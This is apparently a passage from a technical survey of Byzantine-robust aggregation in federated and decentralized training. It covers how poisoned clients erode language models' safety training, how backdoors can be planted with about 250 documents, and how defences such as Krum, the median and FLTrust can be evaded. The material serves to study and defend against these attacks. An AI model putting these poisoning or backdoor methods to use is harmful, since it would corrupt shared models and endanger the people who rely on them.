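*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that most research assumes far too many attackers. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would take 250 million devices. An attacker would have to buy or break into the phones, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the software. Someone with that much access could make more money from bank fraud, and an insider with that much control would probably control the server too.

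They propose much lower limits for systems with thousands to billions of clients. At most 0.1% of clients might train on poisoned data, and at most 0.01% might send updates that an attacker has written directly. The following results are percentages for the plain average.

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% with poisoned data | 0.01% sending false updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
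| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The plain average survives partly because attackers are rarely present. If the server draws 50 clients per round and 0.01% of all clients are malicious, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker.

With robust rules, accuracy fell by less than 1% in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. Norm bounding, which shortens any update longer than a fixed length before averaging, protected the model as well as more complicated rules did. Limiting how much data each client could contribute also protected against poisoned data. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that simple defences that need little computation are enough for real deployments.

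For a large, well-protected phone system, this is a good argument against using a resource-intensive rule that tolerates 40% attackers. It is a weaker argument for using no defence, since false updates from one client in 10,000 still reduce the plain average's accuracy on FEMNIST by ten percentage points. The proposed limits come from surveys and discussions with experts rather than counts of real attackers. They also assume the operator can stop one person from registering thousands of fake clients. The study covers only attacks on overall accuracy, so it does not show that the same defences stop backdoors.

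The argument from scale also fails for small groups. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) considers collaborations among only a few hospitals. In a group of four, one compromised hospital is 25% of the members. A small group should therefore plan for at least one bad member. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that malicious updates are unlikely in such groups because the organisations are bound by contracts and have professionally maintained software, but a contract does not prevent a software fault or a break-in.

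### A test procedure

A designer can test a rule in the following order:

1. Fix f, the data split and the model before comparing rules. If the server samples clients, f should cover the worst round that the designer wants to survive. The data split should be as uneven as the real one.
2. Train without attackers, using first the plain average and then each candidate rule. The difference is what the rule costs when nothing is wrong.
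3. Run several kinds of attack with f Byzantine participants: very large vectors, small shifts in every coordinate, reversed directions and copies of one honest participant. At least one attack should keep the same direction across rounds.
4. Add an attack fitted to the rule and its settings, and search for the size that does the most harm. If the method includes clipping, momentum or mixing, the attacker should know about them.
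5. If backdoors are a concern, measure how often triggered inputs produce the attacker's answer, alongside ordinary accuracy.
6. Repeat every run with at least five random seeds, which change the starting parameters and the order of the data. Report the average and spread for each attack.
7. Judge each rule by its result under the worst attack, together with its cost without attackers. Then repeat the test with a few more Byzantine participants than expected to see how suddenly the rule fails.

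Even without attackers, a robust rule can lose enough accuracy to rule it out. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues with 1,000 clients and uneven data, the plain average, the trimmed mean and norm bounding all reached 86.6% on CIFAR-10. MultiKrum reached 86.2%, the coordinate-wise median 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1%, Krum 46.9% and majority voting on signs 35.1%. The medians' tendency to ignore rare digits can also reduce accuracy when all workers draw from the same distribution. In one such test by Karimireddy and colleagues, with 16 honest workers and one example per mini-batch, the coordinate-wise and geometric medians reached only 75% accuracy.

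Repeated runs matter partly because the worst case is the lowest of several noisy scores. If ten attacks are run once each, the lowest score may come from an unlucky seed rather than a stronger attack.

Almost any rule can look safe when tested against a single crude attack. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) tests a trimmed mean with 20 clients, five of which reverse and double their updates, and calls this a strong test. If the 15 honest clients all sent g, even a plain average would be (15g − 10g)/20 = 0.25g, so training would slow down but still move in the right direction. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about attackers whose updates stay within the spread of honest ones.

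Testing across several conditions is more informative. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) varies the attack, the dataset and the Byzantine fraction, and measures the "robustness tax" that defences impose. It reports that MultiKrum withstands large false updates but fails against subtle ones and when clients' data differ strongly. It also proposes a competing rule, so an independent test would be useful. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* adapts existing attacks to uneven data, and warns that attacks not designed for such data may create a false sense of security.

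*ByzFL* (2025) introduces an open-source Python library for designing and comparing robust federated learning methods. A shared library makes it easier to run every rule on the same data and attacks, and other researchers can repeat the comparison. But ready-made attacks may not target a new rule's weakness, so the rule's designer still has to write an attack tailored to it. The designer also has to choose a realistic f.

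## What can be done when half or more may be malicious

No rule that uses only the reports can tolerate a Byzantine share of one half or more. To get past this limit, the server needs more than the reports, such as a few examples it trusts or the ability to recompute some of the work. It can also return several answers and leave the choice to someone who can test them. Fake identities weaken all of these methods.

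### Zeno: testing each gradient on trusted examples

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, have the server try out each gradient before using it. One round works as follows:

1. The server waits for all n gradients, then draws a small random sample of trusted examples.
2. It gives each gradient u a score, where x is the current parameters, γ the step size, f_r the loss on the sample and ρ a small constant:

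   score = f_r(x) − f_r(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

3. It averages the n − b gradients with the highest scores, where b is the assumed number of Byzantine workers.

The score is the drop in loss that the gradient would produce, minus a penalty for the gradient's length. Suppose the loss is x²/2, the model is at x = 1 and γ is 0.1. Before the penalty, an honest gradient of 1 scores 0.095 because it reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.405. A false gradient of −1 scores −0.105. A false gradient of −0.1, a short reversed vector of the kind that defeated Krum, scores −0.01. If seven of ten workers send −1, Zeno with b = 7 still averages the three honest gradients.

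The proof requires only one honest worker, provided that b is at least the true number f. If b is too low, the average must include at least one Byzantine gradient. Setting b too high is also costly. The bound on the average squared gradient contains a term that more rounds do not reduce,

2(b − f + 1)(n − f)V/(n − b)²,

where V is the variance of an honest gradient. With 20 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, this is 0.25V at b = 12 and 5V at b = 16.

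Xie and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers, 8 or 12 of them faulty, and used only four trusted examples per round. The faulty workers either trained on false labels or all sent the same reversed gradient. When 12 workers sent the reversed gradient, training diverged under every other rule tested (the mean, the coordinate-wise median and Krum) but not under Zeno. Neither fault was designed to exploit Zeno's score. An update that plants a backdoor while lowering the loss on ordinary examples could score well.

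If the server draws the sample after the gradients arrive, attackers cannot fit their gradients to it. The proof also assumes fresh samples whose average loss equals the true loss. A server that reuses the same hundred examples every round does not meet that condition.

### FLTrust: comparing directions

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use a fixed set of trusted examples, called the root dataset, to compute a reference update. In each round:

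1. The server trains the current model on the root dataset, just as a client would on its own data, and obtains an update g₀.
2. It gives each client's update gᵢ a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative.
3. It rescales every gᵢ to the length of g₀.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

The combined update can never point against g₀, but attackers can pull it sideways. Suppose g₀ is (1, 0) and two honest clients send (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Three attackers who send (−100, 0) get no weight, and the result is (0.8, 0). If all three instead send the same vector at 45 degrees to g₀, each gets nearly as much weight as an honest client, and the result is about (0.75, 0.40).

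Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets with 100 trusted examples. When 20% of clients were malicious, its error rate was at most four percentage points higher than that of plain averaging without an attack. On CIFAR-10, under an attack designed against FLTrust, the error rate was 20% with FLTrust, 58% with Krum, 69% with the trimmed mean and 82% with the coordinate-wise median.

FLTrust withstood such tailored attacks when roughly 40% to 60% of participants were malicious, depending on the dataset. Cao and colleagues also claim 90% for one version of the handwritten-digit dataset, but their summary of the tailored attacks gives only "over 40%" for the same data. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

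The clients' reports are still useful. On those digits, training on the 100 trusted examples alone gave an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% when clients took part. The theorem for FLTrust does not explain this gain, because its error bound holds even if every client is malicious. The bound therefore relies only on the root dataset, and it grows with √(d/|D₀|), where d is the number of parameters and |D₀| is the number of trusted examples. With a million parameters and 100 examples, that factor is 100.

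### When the trusted data are unrepresentative

Cao and colleagues also tested root datasets with increasing shares drawn from a single class. The table gives error rates in percent for tasks with ten classes, where random guessing would give 90%. In the attacked runs, 20% of the clients were malicious and used the attack designed against FLTrust.

| Share of trusted examples from one class | Digits, no attack | Digits, attacked | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked |
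|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5 | 6 | 18 | 20 |
| 40% | 6 | 8 | 18 | 27 |
| 60% | 8 | 13 | 21 | 68 |
| 80% | 11 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100% | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

On CIFAR-10, a 60% bias lowers accuracy by only three percentage points without attackers but makes the model nearly useless with them. An operator who tested the system only without attackers would probably miss the problem.

Zeno has the same weakness. If the trusted sample contains no examples of a rare disease, ruining the model's performance on that disease does not lower an update's score. An honest hospital that specialises in the disease may score badly, since its update does little for the patients in the sample. The server should therefore collect trusted examples from every group whose results matter and protect them from tampering. Both methods also require the server to see individual updates, which rules out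 ordinary secure aggregation.

### Returning a list of answers

A server without trusted data can still narrow the possibilities. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies list-decodable learning, in which an algorithm returns at most m answers and guarantees that at least one is within ε of the truth. The idea comes from error-correcting codes, where a badly damaged message may have several plausible readings.

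The list has to grow as the honest fraction, 1 − α, shrinks. Suppose 20 of 100 participants are honest and send values near 0. The other 80 can form four groups of 20, with values near 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000. Any of the five groups could be the honest one, so the list needs five answers. In general, it needs at least 1/(1 − α) answers, rounded down.

A short list of answers is possible because false reports that resemble the honest ones can shift an answer only slightly, while those that differ greatly form separate clusters. Charikar and colleagues prove that, when at most half of the data are honest, one answer on the list can be within about σ/√(1 − α) of the true mean, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here α is the malicious fraction of the data, and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the honest data in any direction. The distance is about 2σ when a quarter of the data are honest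 and 5σ when 4% are.

Random sampling is a cruder way to build a list. If three honest examples are enough to fit a model and 20% of the examples are honest, a random triple is entirely honest with probability 0.2³, or one in 125. Fitting a model to each of 375 random triples gives a 95% chance that at least one used only honest data. But if the model needs ten examples, only about one group in ten million is entirely honest.

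Someone must eventually choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues estimate that this takes a number of trusted examples proportional to log m, so a little trusted data is enough when the list is short.

### LiD-FL: voting on which models to keep

Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, apply the idea to federated learning. The server keeps a list of q models and updates it in each round:

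1. It picks one model and one client at random, and sends the model to the client.
2. The client trains the model on its own data and returns the update. A Byzantine client returns anything.
3. The server adds the updated model to the list, which now has q + 1 entries.
4. Every client receives the whole list and votes for one model. Honest clients choose the one with the lowest loss on their own validation data.
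5. The server drops the model with the fewest votes.

This vote can succeed with an honest minority because a good model only has to avoid last place. Suppose seven of 35 clients are honest and q is 5. If all seven vote for the same model, the attackers would need 35 votes, seven for each of the other five models, even to force a tie for last place, but they have only 28.

If the honest clients split four to three, the attackers have enough votes to eliminate the honest clients' first choice. Only one model is removed per round, so the second choice stays, and little is lost if the two models are about equally good. The convergence theorem therefore requires accurate validation. With 80% of clients Byzantine and q = 5, an honest client's estimate of each model's loss must be accurate with probability above about 97%. The theorem also gives a minimum number of clients, but this number is too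 low because a step in the proof omits a square.

Progress is slow when few clients are honest. A round is certain to help only if the server picks both the best model and an honest client, which happens with probability (1 − α)/q. That works out to one round in five when 60% of clients are Byzantine, and one in 25 when 80% are.

Liu and colleagues tested six attacks using handwritten characters from 62 classes, with similar data on all 35 clients. The table gives a simple linear classifier's lowest accuracy across the attacks. The other rules were the plain average, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and norm bounding.

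| Byzantine share | LiD-FL | Best of the other rules |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57% | 24% |
| 60% | 55% | 2% |
| 80% | 49% | 1% |

The last two rows are little use for judging the other rules, since nobody expects them to work when more than half of the clients are malicious. The LiD-FL figures are for the best model on the final list, so they assume that the user picks that model. An honest client can find it with its own data, but a server that wants to publish one model still needs trusted examples. Sending q + 1 models to every client in every round would also take a lot of bandwidth for large models.

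### Checking a sample of the work

A server that assigns the tasks and can repeat them can catch cheats directly. Volunteer computing, in which members of the public run parts of a large calculation on their own machines, faces the same problem. According to *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems*, repeating every task and voting at least doubles the work and works poorly when there are many saboteurs, while spot-checking adds only a fraction more work.

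Suppose a participant completes N tasks and falsifies a share s of them. The server recomputes each task with probability a, choosing which ones only after the results arrive. A false result escapes with probability 1 − a, so the chance of catching the participant at least once is

1 − (1 − a)^(sN).

For 1,000 tasks, this gives:

| Audit rate a | 1 false result | 10 false results | 100 false results |
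|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

The formula does not depend on the number of honest participants, so the method works even if almost everyone is cheating. If the server expels cheats when it first catches them, each gets an average of at most (1 − a)/a false results through, where a is the audit rate. That is 19 at a 5% audit rate, so 60 cheats among 100 participants would contribute an average of at most about 1,140 false results to a project with 100,000 tasks. The server can reduce this number by also discarding everything an expelled participant has sent. A cheat's best plan is then to falsify about 20 results and stop, which gets an average of seven false results through.

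Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2008), in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, point out that checking a task often takes as much work as doing it. With 1,000 participants, a 5% audit rate requires the server to do the work of 50. They also note that some answers are more likely than others, so a lazy participant who always answers "no" may be right 99% of the time. That participant would return only ten false results in 1,000 tasks, so a 5% audit rate would have a 40% chance of exposing them.

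Spot checks suit large searches and simulations, where one false result does limited harm. In training, a single huge gradient can ruin the model before an audit finds it, so the server still needs to limit each update. To check a gradient, the server must also be able to reproduce the calculation, including the random choice of examples. It can't do this in federated learning on private data, because it doesn't have the data. Even where it can, recomputing a gradient would not reveal that the data behind it were false.

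### Fake identities

A limit on the Byzantine fraction offers little protection if one attacker can register many participants. With 100 honest participants, 50 fake ones reach the one-third limit and 100 reach one half. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about how evenly resources are distributed and how well participants coordinate. One remedy is to have a trusted agency certify identities.

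The methods in this section help less when an attacker can create fake identities. Liu and colleagues give such identities as a reason not to assume an honest majority, but LiD-FL still assumes a minimum honest fraction, and an attacker can push the true fraction below any minimum by registering more accounts. If 900 fakes join 100 honest clients, LiD-FL's list needs ten models, and only one round in 100 is certain to help. In FLTrust, ten times as many fakes with positive trust scores get ten times as much total weight.

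Spot checks fail if an expelled cheat can return under a new name. If the server checks 5% of tasks, an attacker who uses each identity for only one task gets 95% of its false results accepted. The server can require more work to establish a new identity, for example by checking all of a newcomer's first 20 tasks. The attacker must then do 20 tasks honestly with each new account before a false result can go unchecked.

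When the machines belong to a group of organisations, the server can avoid the problem by first combining each verified owner's reports into one. If five companies supply 100 machines, n is then five, and a company that adds another thousand machines still has only one report.

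## Training language models with untrusted participants

Robust aggregation rules work on any list of numbers, including the parameters of a language model. But participants who fine-tune a language model together often send pairs of small matrices, and only the product of each pair changes the model. A rule that limits the error in each matrix may not limit the error in the product. Attackers may also have goals that hardly affect the model's average loss, such as making it answer dangerous requests.

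### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a particular kind of data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this with less computing power and memory by leaving each large weight matrix W fixed and training two thin matrices, B and A, which together form an adapter. The model then uses W + BA in place of W.

*FLoRIST* (2025) gives the sizes for an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix W. If the rank, which is the inner dimension B and A share, is 16, then B is 8,192 × 16 and A is 16 × 8,192. Together they hold 262,144 numbers, compared with about 67 million in W, so a client sends 256 times less data.

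Many federated systems average the Bs and the As separately and then multiply the two averages, which is not the same as averaging the products. Suppose each matrix is a single number. One honest client sends B = 1 and A = 1, and another sends B = −1 and A = −1. Both products are 1, so each client's update would raise the weight by 1. But the average B and the average A are both 0, so the weight does not change.

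For m clients, *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) expands the product of the averaged LoRA matrices B and A into m² terms, each with weight 1/m². With ten clients, each client's own product gets a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/10, and the other 90 terms pair one client's B with another client's A. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) extends the calculation to clients with unequal weights, and *CFLoRA* (2026) points out that the error compounds over successive rounds.

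Robust rules have the same problem. Suppose a Byzantine client joins the two honest ones and sends B = 1 and A = −1. The median of the Bs is 1 and the median of the As is −1, so the weight falls by 1, although both honest clients' updates would raise it by 1. Each number the attacker sent matches one from an honest client. The median of the three products (1, 1 and −1) would have been 1.

Honest clients usually start each round from the same B and A, so their matrices will rarely differ this much. Even so, the median no longer guarantees that the product of B and A, which is what changes the model, stays within the honest range. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that servers which check the two matrices separately may never check their product.

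Several methods compute the average of the products exactly. *FLoRA* (2024) stacks the clients' matrices into one larger adapter, but *FedFit* (2026) notes that the rank of the exact average can be as high as the number of clients times the original rank. Ten clients with adapters of rank 16 could need rank 160. *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) keeps the separately averaged matrices and adds the remaining difference to W. A single attacker can still control the average even when it is computed exactly.

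To make aggregation more robust, the server can instead freeze A, as FFA-LoRA does to avoid the averaging error. All clients then share the same A and send only B, so a limit on the error in B also limits the error in BA. The server can also apply a distance-based rule to the products without building the full matrices, because it can calculate the distance between two products of rank 16 from 16 × 16 matrices. Krum avoids the problem if it compares products, because it returns one client's pair unchanged.

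### Attacks on safety training

In federated instruction tuning, clients fine-tune a shared model on instructions paired with good responses. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when some clients train on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. These clients follow the training procedure exactly, but their data are malicious. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on newer models.

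Both groups used ten clients, three of them malicious, and ran 100 rounds. The table gives their results for one pair of honest and malicious datasets. "Safe" is the percentage of answers to harmful requests that MD-Judge, a language model trained for this task, classified as safe. "Useful" is a score for answers to ordinary questions, and higher is better. These scores are comparable only within one model.

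| Rule | Llama 2 7B: safe | Llama 2 7B: useful | Llama 3.1 8B: safe | Llama 3.1 8B: useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no attack | 66% | 4.19 | 76% | 2.72 |
| Average | 26% | 4.14 | 15% | 3.18 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 24% | 3.88 | – | – |
| Trimmed mean | 26% | 4.20 | 11% | 3.16 |
| Krum | 28% | 4.16 | – | – |
| MultiKrum | – | – | 21% | 2.96 |
| DnC | 25% | 4.00 | 17% | 2.95 |

DnC, the filtering defence that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed, did well against attacks on image recognition. Here, no rule came close to restoring the original safety, while usefulness changed little or rose.

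However, the experiments do not show that these rules fail within their limits, because the server drew only three clients per round. With three malicious clients among ten, at least two of the three drawn are malicious in 22 of the 120 possible samples, so the median has no guarantee in 18% of rounds. Krum's original theorem requires at least five reports to tolerate one attacker, so the theorem never applied here.

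Sampling is probably only part of the explanation. In a separate test with six honest and four malicious clients, Ye and colleagues compared the directions of the updates and found no separate clusters. Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients. The researchers suggest that both groups teach the model much the same behavior, which is to answer directly and in detail without refusing. If so, a rule that looks for unusual updates would have difficulty detecting the malicious ones.

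Tao and colleagues also varied the number of malicious clients under plain averaging. With the same datasets, the share of safe answers fell from 76% without attackers to 21% when two of the ten clients were malicious, then more slowly to 15% with three and 8% with five.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) studies a different attack on federated instruction tuning, which introduces bias by exploiting a model's tendency to refuse requests. When 20% of clients were malicious, helpfulness tended to fall along with safety, which the paper attributes to the smaller share of honest examples.

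Robust rules have had mixed results against attacks on a language model's general quality. In one experiment in *FedLNS* (2026), the share of malicious clients rose from zero to 40%. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, increased by 28% with the plain average, 18% with the median and 17% with MultiKrum. The trimmed mean (36%) and norm bounding (48%) did worse than the plain average. The paper's own method limited the increase to 3%, but the model it trained had a perplexity of about 1,247 even without attackers. Such a model is about as uncertain as one choosing at random among 1,247 tokens (words or parts of words), so the results may not carry over to useful models. In experiments on training-data leakage in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), MultiKrum kept the only malicious client and discarded honest ones.

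### Repairing the model or recognising the attack

A server can repair the combined model without identifying the attackers. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the attacked Llama 2 model on 1,000 examples that paired ordinary requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with safe ones. When another language model wrote the examples, the share of safe answers rose from 26% to 84%, above the 66% without an attack, and the usefulness score was 4.23. Examples from an existing dataset raised the share of safe answers only to 44%. When the attacked model wrote its own examples, the share reached 73%, but the usefulness score fell to 3.73. The tests used openly harmful requests, so they do not show whether this repair would remove a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

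Tao and colleagues try to recognise malicious updates instead. Before training starts, the server simulates honest and malicious clients and labels their updates. It then trains a simple classifier on the changes to B in the model's first layer, and uses the classifier's output to give suspicious clients less weight. In the best version, each client also trains a second adapter used only for detection. On Llama 3.1, 77% of answers were safe with three malicious clients and 75% with five.

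The classifier had labelled examples to learn from, so it found a difference that the distance-based rules had missed. Like the trusted examples in Zeno and FLTrust, these labelled examples give the server information beyond the clients' reports. But the server has to anticipate the attack, and in these tests the malicious training examples came from the same datasets that the attackers used. The classifier also needs clients to start from the same random adapter values as in the simulation, and it may work poorly on a different base model. In the researchers' measurements, the second adapter doubled the memory used for training. Clients train this adapter themselves, so a malicious client might train it on harmless data.

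### How open training runs screen updates

Some projects train language models from scratch on computers that strangers contribute over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Templar-1B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters that anyone could help train. Participants, called peers, registered on a blockchain and earned tokens for useful updates. A validator screened the updates with a system called Gauntlet, which works as follows:

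1. It runs cheap checks on many peers, such as whether an update arrived on time and whether the peer's copy of the model is up to date.
2. It picks a few peers at random, five per round in this run, and measures how much each one's update reduces the loss on random training text.
3. It repeats the measurement on text that it had assigned to that peer. A peer that did its own work should improve the model more on its assigned text, while one that copied another peer's update should not.
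4. It combines these results into a running score for each peer and selects the highest scorers, 15 in this run.

The selected updates are then scaled to the same length and averaged. Each model parameter moves by a fixed step, up or down depending on the sign of its coordinate in the average.

The second step resembles Zeno's test on trusted examples and could miss a backdoor for the same reason. The validator also scores only five updates per round, so with at least 15 peers, each peer goes an average of three or more rounds between full evaluations. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system may miss some malicious behaviour and that a peer can send a bad update before its score falls. Equal scaling stops one huge update from dominating, but it does not correct the update's direction.

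Templar-1B performed about as well on three standard tests as a similar model trained in the ordinary way. In controlled simulations, the scoring system correctly ranked an ordinary peer, one that processed twice as much data and one that had fallen three rounds behind, but none of these peers was trying to deceive it. The researchers report that equal scaling greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine peers in practice, but they give no figures.

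In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used the same screening system for a much larger run, training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 different peers contributed during the run. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and the system used those from 16.9 of them. The system deliberately keeps spare peers and also rejects honest work of low quality, so the difference is not a count of attackers.

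| | Templar-1B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Anyone | Anyone |
| Main screening | Change in loss, with a check on assigned text | Same |
| Limit on size | All updates scaled to equal length | Updates scaled relative to their median length |
| Combination | Average of 15 updates, then the sign | Average of up to 20 updates |

Neither run takes a median of the updates themselves or uses a distance-based rule. Covenant-72B uses a median only to control their length.

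Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, an older model of similar size trained in a data centre. This shows that open participation can produce a working model at this scale. But nobody knows how many peers were malicious, and the main experiments included no planted attackers, so the result does not establish what fraction of malicious peers the system can tolerate.

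Gauntlet also uses payments to discourage fake identities. Rewards grow with the square of the difference between a peer's score and the lowest score, which is meant to make one strong peer more profitable than several weak ones. This may deter people who want the tokens, but a saboteur may be willing to lose money. Templar-1B relied on the validator with the largest financial stake to publish the list of selected peers, so the run still needed a trusted party, even though strangers could join.

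### When 250 documents are enough

The poisoned fraction of the training data can be a misleading measure of how much an attacker needs to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They trained 72 models, with three random seeds for each combination of settings.

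The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The larger models were trained on far more clean text, since the standard amount is about 20 tokens per parameter. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same average length, roughly 620 times as many as the attack needed.

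Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. They found a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Suppose 1,000 organisations each contribute 1,000 documents to a shared training set. One malicious organisation is 0.1% of the participants and can supply 250 poisoned documents. If the group grows to 100,000 organisations, the malicious share falls to 0.001%, but the attacker can still supply 250. We therefore learn little about the risk from this kind of poisoning by knowing that fewer than half of the participants are malicious.

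The study mixed the poisoned documents into ordinary training, where nothing separates one contributor's gradients from another's, so it did not test robust aggregation. A median rule might reject an update from a participant who trained only on poisoned text. The results show that adding clean data is a poor defence, but they do not show that every aggregation rule would fail.

The threshold of 250 poisoned examples is not universal. The experiments covered simple backdoors and models of up to 13 billion parameters, and more complex behaviour might need more examples. When the researchers put many poisoned examples in each training batch, the attack needed more of them in total. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors, but the study did not test whether backdoors from initial training would survive realistic safety training.

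### Which guarantees carry over

The robustness coefficient κ still limits how far the combined update can be from the honest average, as long as the server applies the rule to the quantity that changes the model. For adapters, that quantity is the product BA, or B alone when all clients share a fixed A. The limits on the number of Byzantine participants also still apply, and they apply to the participants sampled in each round.

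A model can still behave unsafely in some cases even when the error in the average update is small. Suppose one in 1,000 honest training examples teaches the model to refuse a harmful request, and an attack raises the loss on those examples by 5. The average loss on honest data rises by only 0.005. If the model otherwise had the lowest possible loss, it would still satisfy a guarantee that its loss is within 0.01 of that minimum, even though it might now answer many harmful requests. A backdoor need not raise the loss on honest data at all if its trigger never appears there.

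The operator therefore needs to test important behaviours directly on the combined model and repeat those tests after any safety training. Where the operator can see the training data, it also makes sense to limit the number of examples from each verified source rather than their percentage, because a percentage limit allows more poisoned examples as the dataset grows.

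## Voting among language models whose errors are correlated

A majority of language models can be wrong even when none of them is malicious, because models often make the same mistakes. Votes from nine models may carry less information than two independent votes, and a single false document can mislead all nine models. This can happen even when the models never see each other's answers.

### How many independent voters a group is worth

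Score each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, and let ρ be the correlation between any two voters' scores. If each score has variance v, the average of n scores has variance

v · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

The average of N independent scores has variance v/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

N = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Voters | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
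| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 even a thousand voters carry less information than two independent ones.

The formula describes how much the share of correct votes varies, but not how likely the majority is to be correct. In each of the three groups below, voters answer yes-or-no questions and are correct 80% of the time on average, and ρ is 0.25.

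| How the errors arise | Large majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| Voters are always right on half the questions and right 60% of the time on the rest | almost never |
| On a quarter of the questions, all voters copy one answer; otherwise they err independently | 5% of the time |
| Voters are right 90% of the time on four questions in five and 40% of the time on the fifth | 20% of the time |

He and Yu (2026) make the general point in *The Honest Quorum Problem* that pairwise correlation (ρ) does not determine how often many voters fail together. A high ρ is a reason to distrust a vote, but a designer cannot calculate a safe threshold from it.

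### Measured correlation between models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. It uses multiple-choice answers from 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
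| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

These percentages show that wrong votes tend to concentrate on one option, but they are not values of ρ, because they cover only questions that both models missed. If all HELM questions were alike, 60% agreement would mean that about three quarters of the wrong models chose the same option. Suppose 12 of 20 honest models are right. The right answer is certain to beat up to eight colluders if the other eight honest models split 3–3–2 among the wrong options, but only up to five if they split 6–1–1.

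Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Mislabelled questions may also inflate the agreement, because two models that both give the true answer then count as making the same mistake.

Using models from different companies helps only a little. When two models both answered a Hugging Face question wrong, sharing a company added about seven percentage points to their rate of agreement, and sharing an architecture added about eight. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their joint errors about 13 percentage points more often than two average models did.

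Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. The rating errors of two average models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. If every pair had that correlation, averaging all 20 ratings would be worth about 1.5 independent raters. But the researchers measured errors against their own ratings, so some of the correlation may reflect the models disagreeing with them about what makes a good match.

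Newer models still make the same mistakes as each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. A majority vote of 15 independent voters, each right 70% of the time, would be right on 95% of yes-or-no questions. Weaker models may also have lowered the vote's accuracy. An operator needs labelled questions to know which model is best.

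On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, and the paper concludes that the group "knows" the answers but cannot agree on them. That is weak evidence of knowledge, since 15 independent random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong, so no way of choosing among their answers could have helped.

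### Copies and separately built voters

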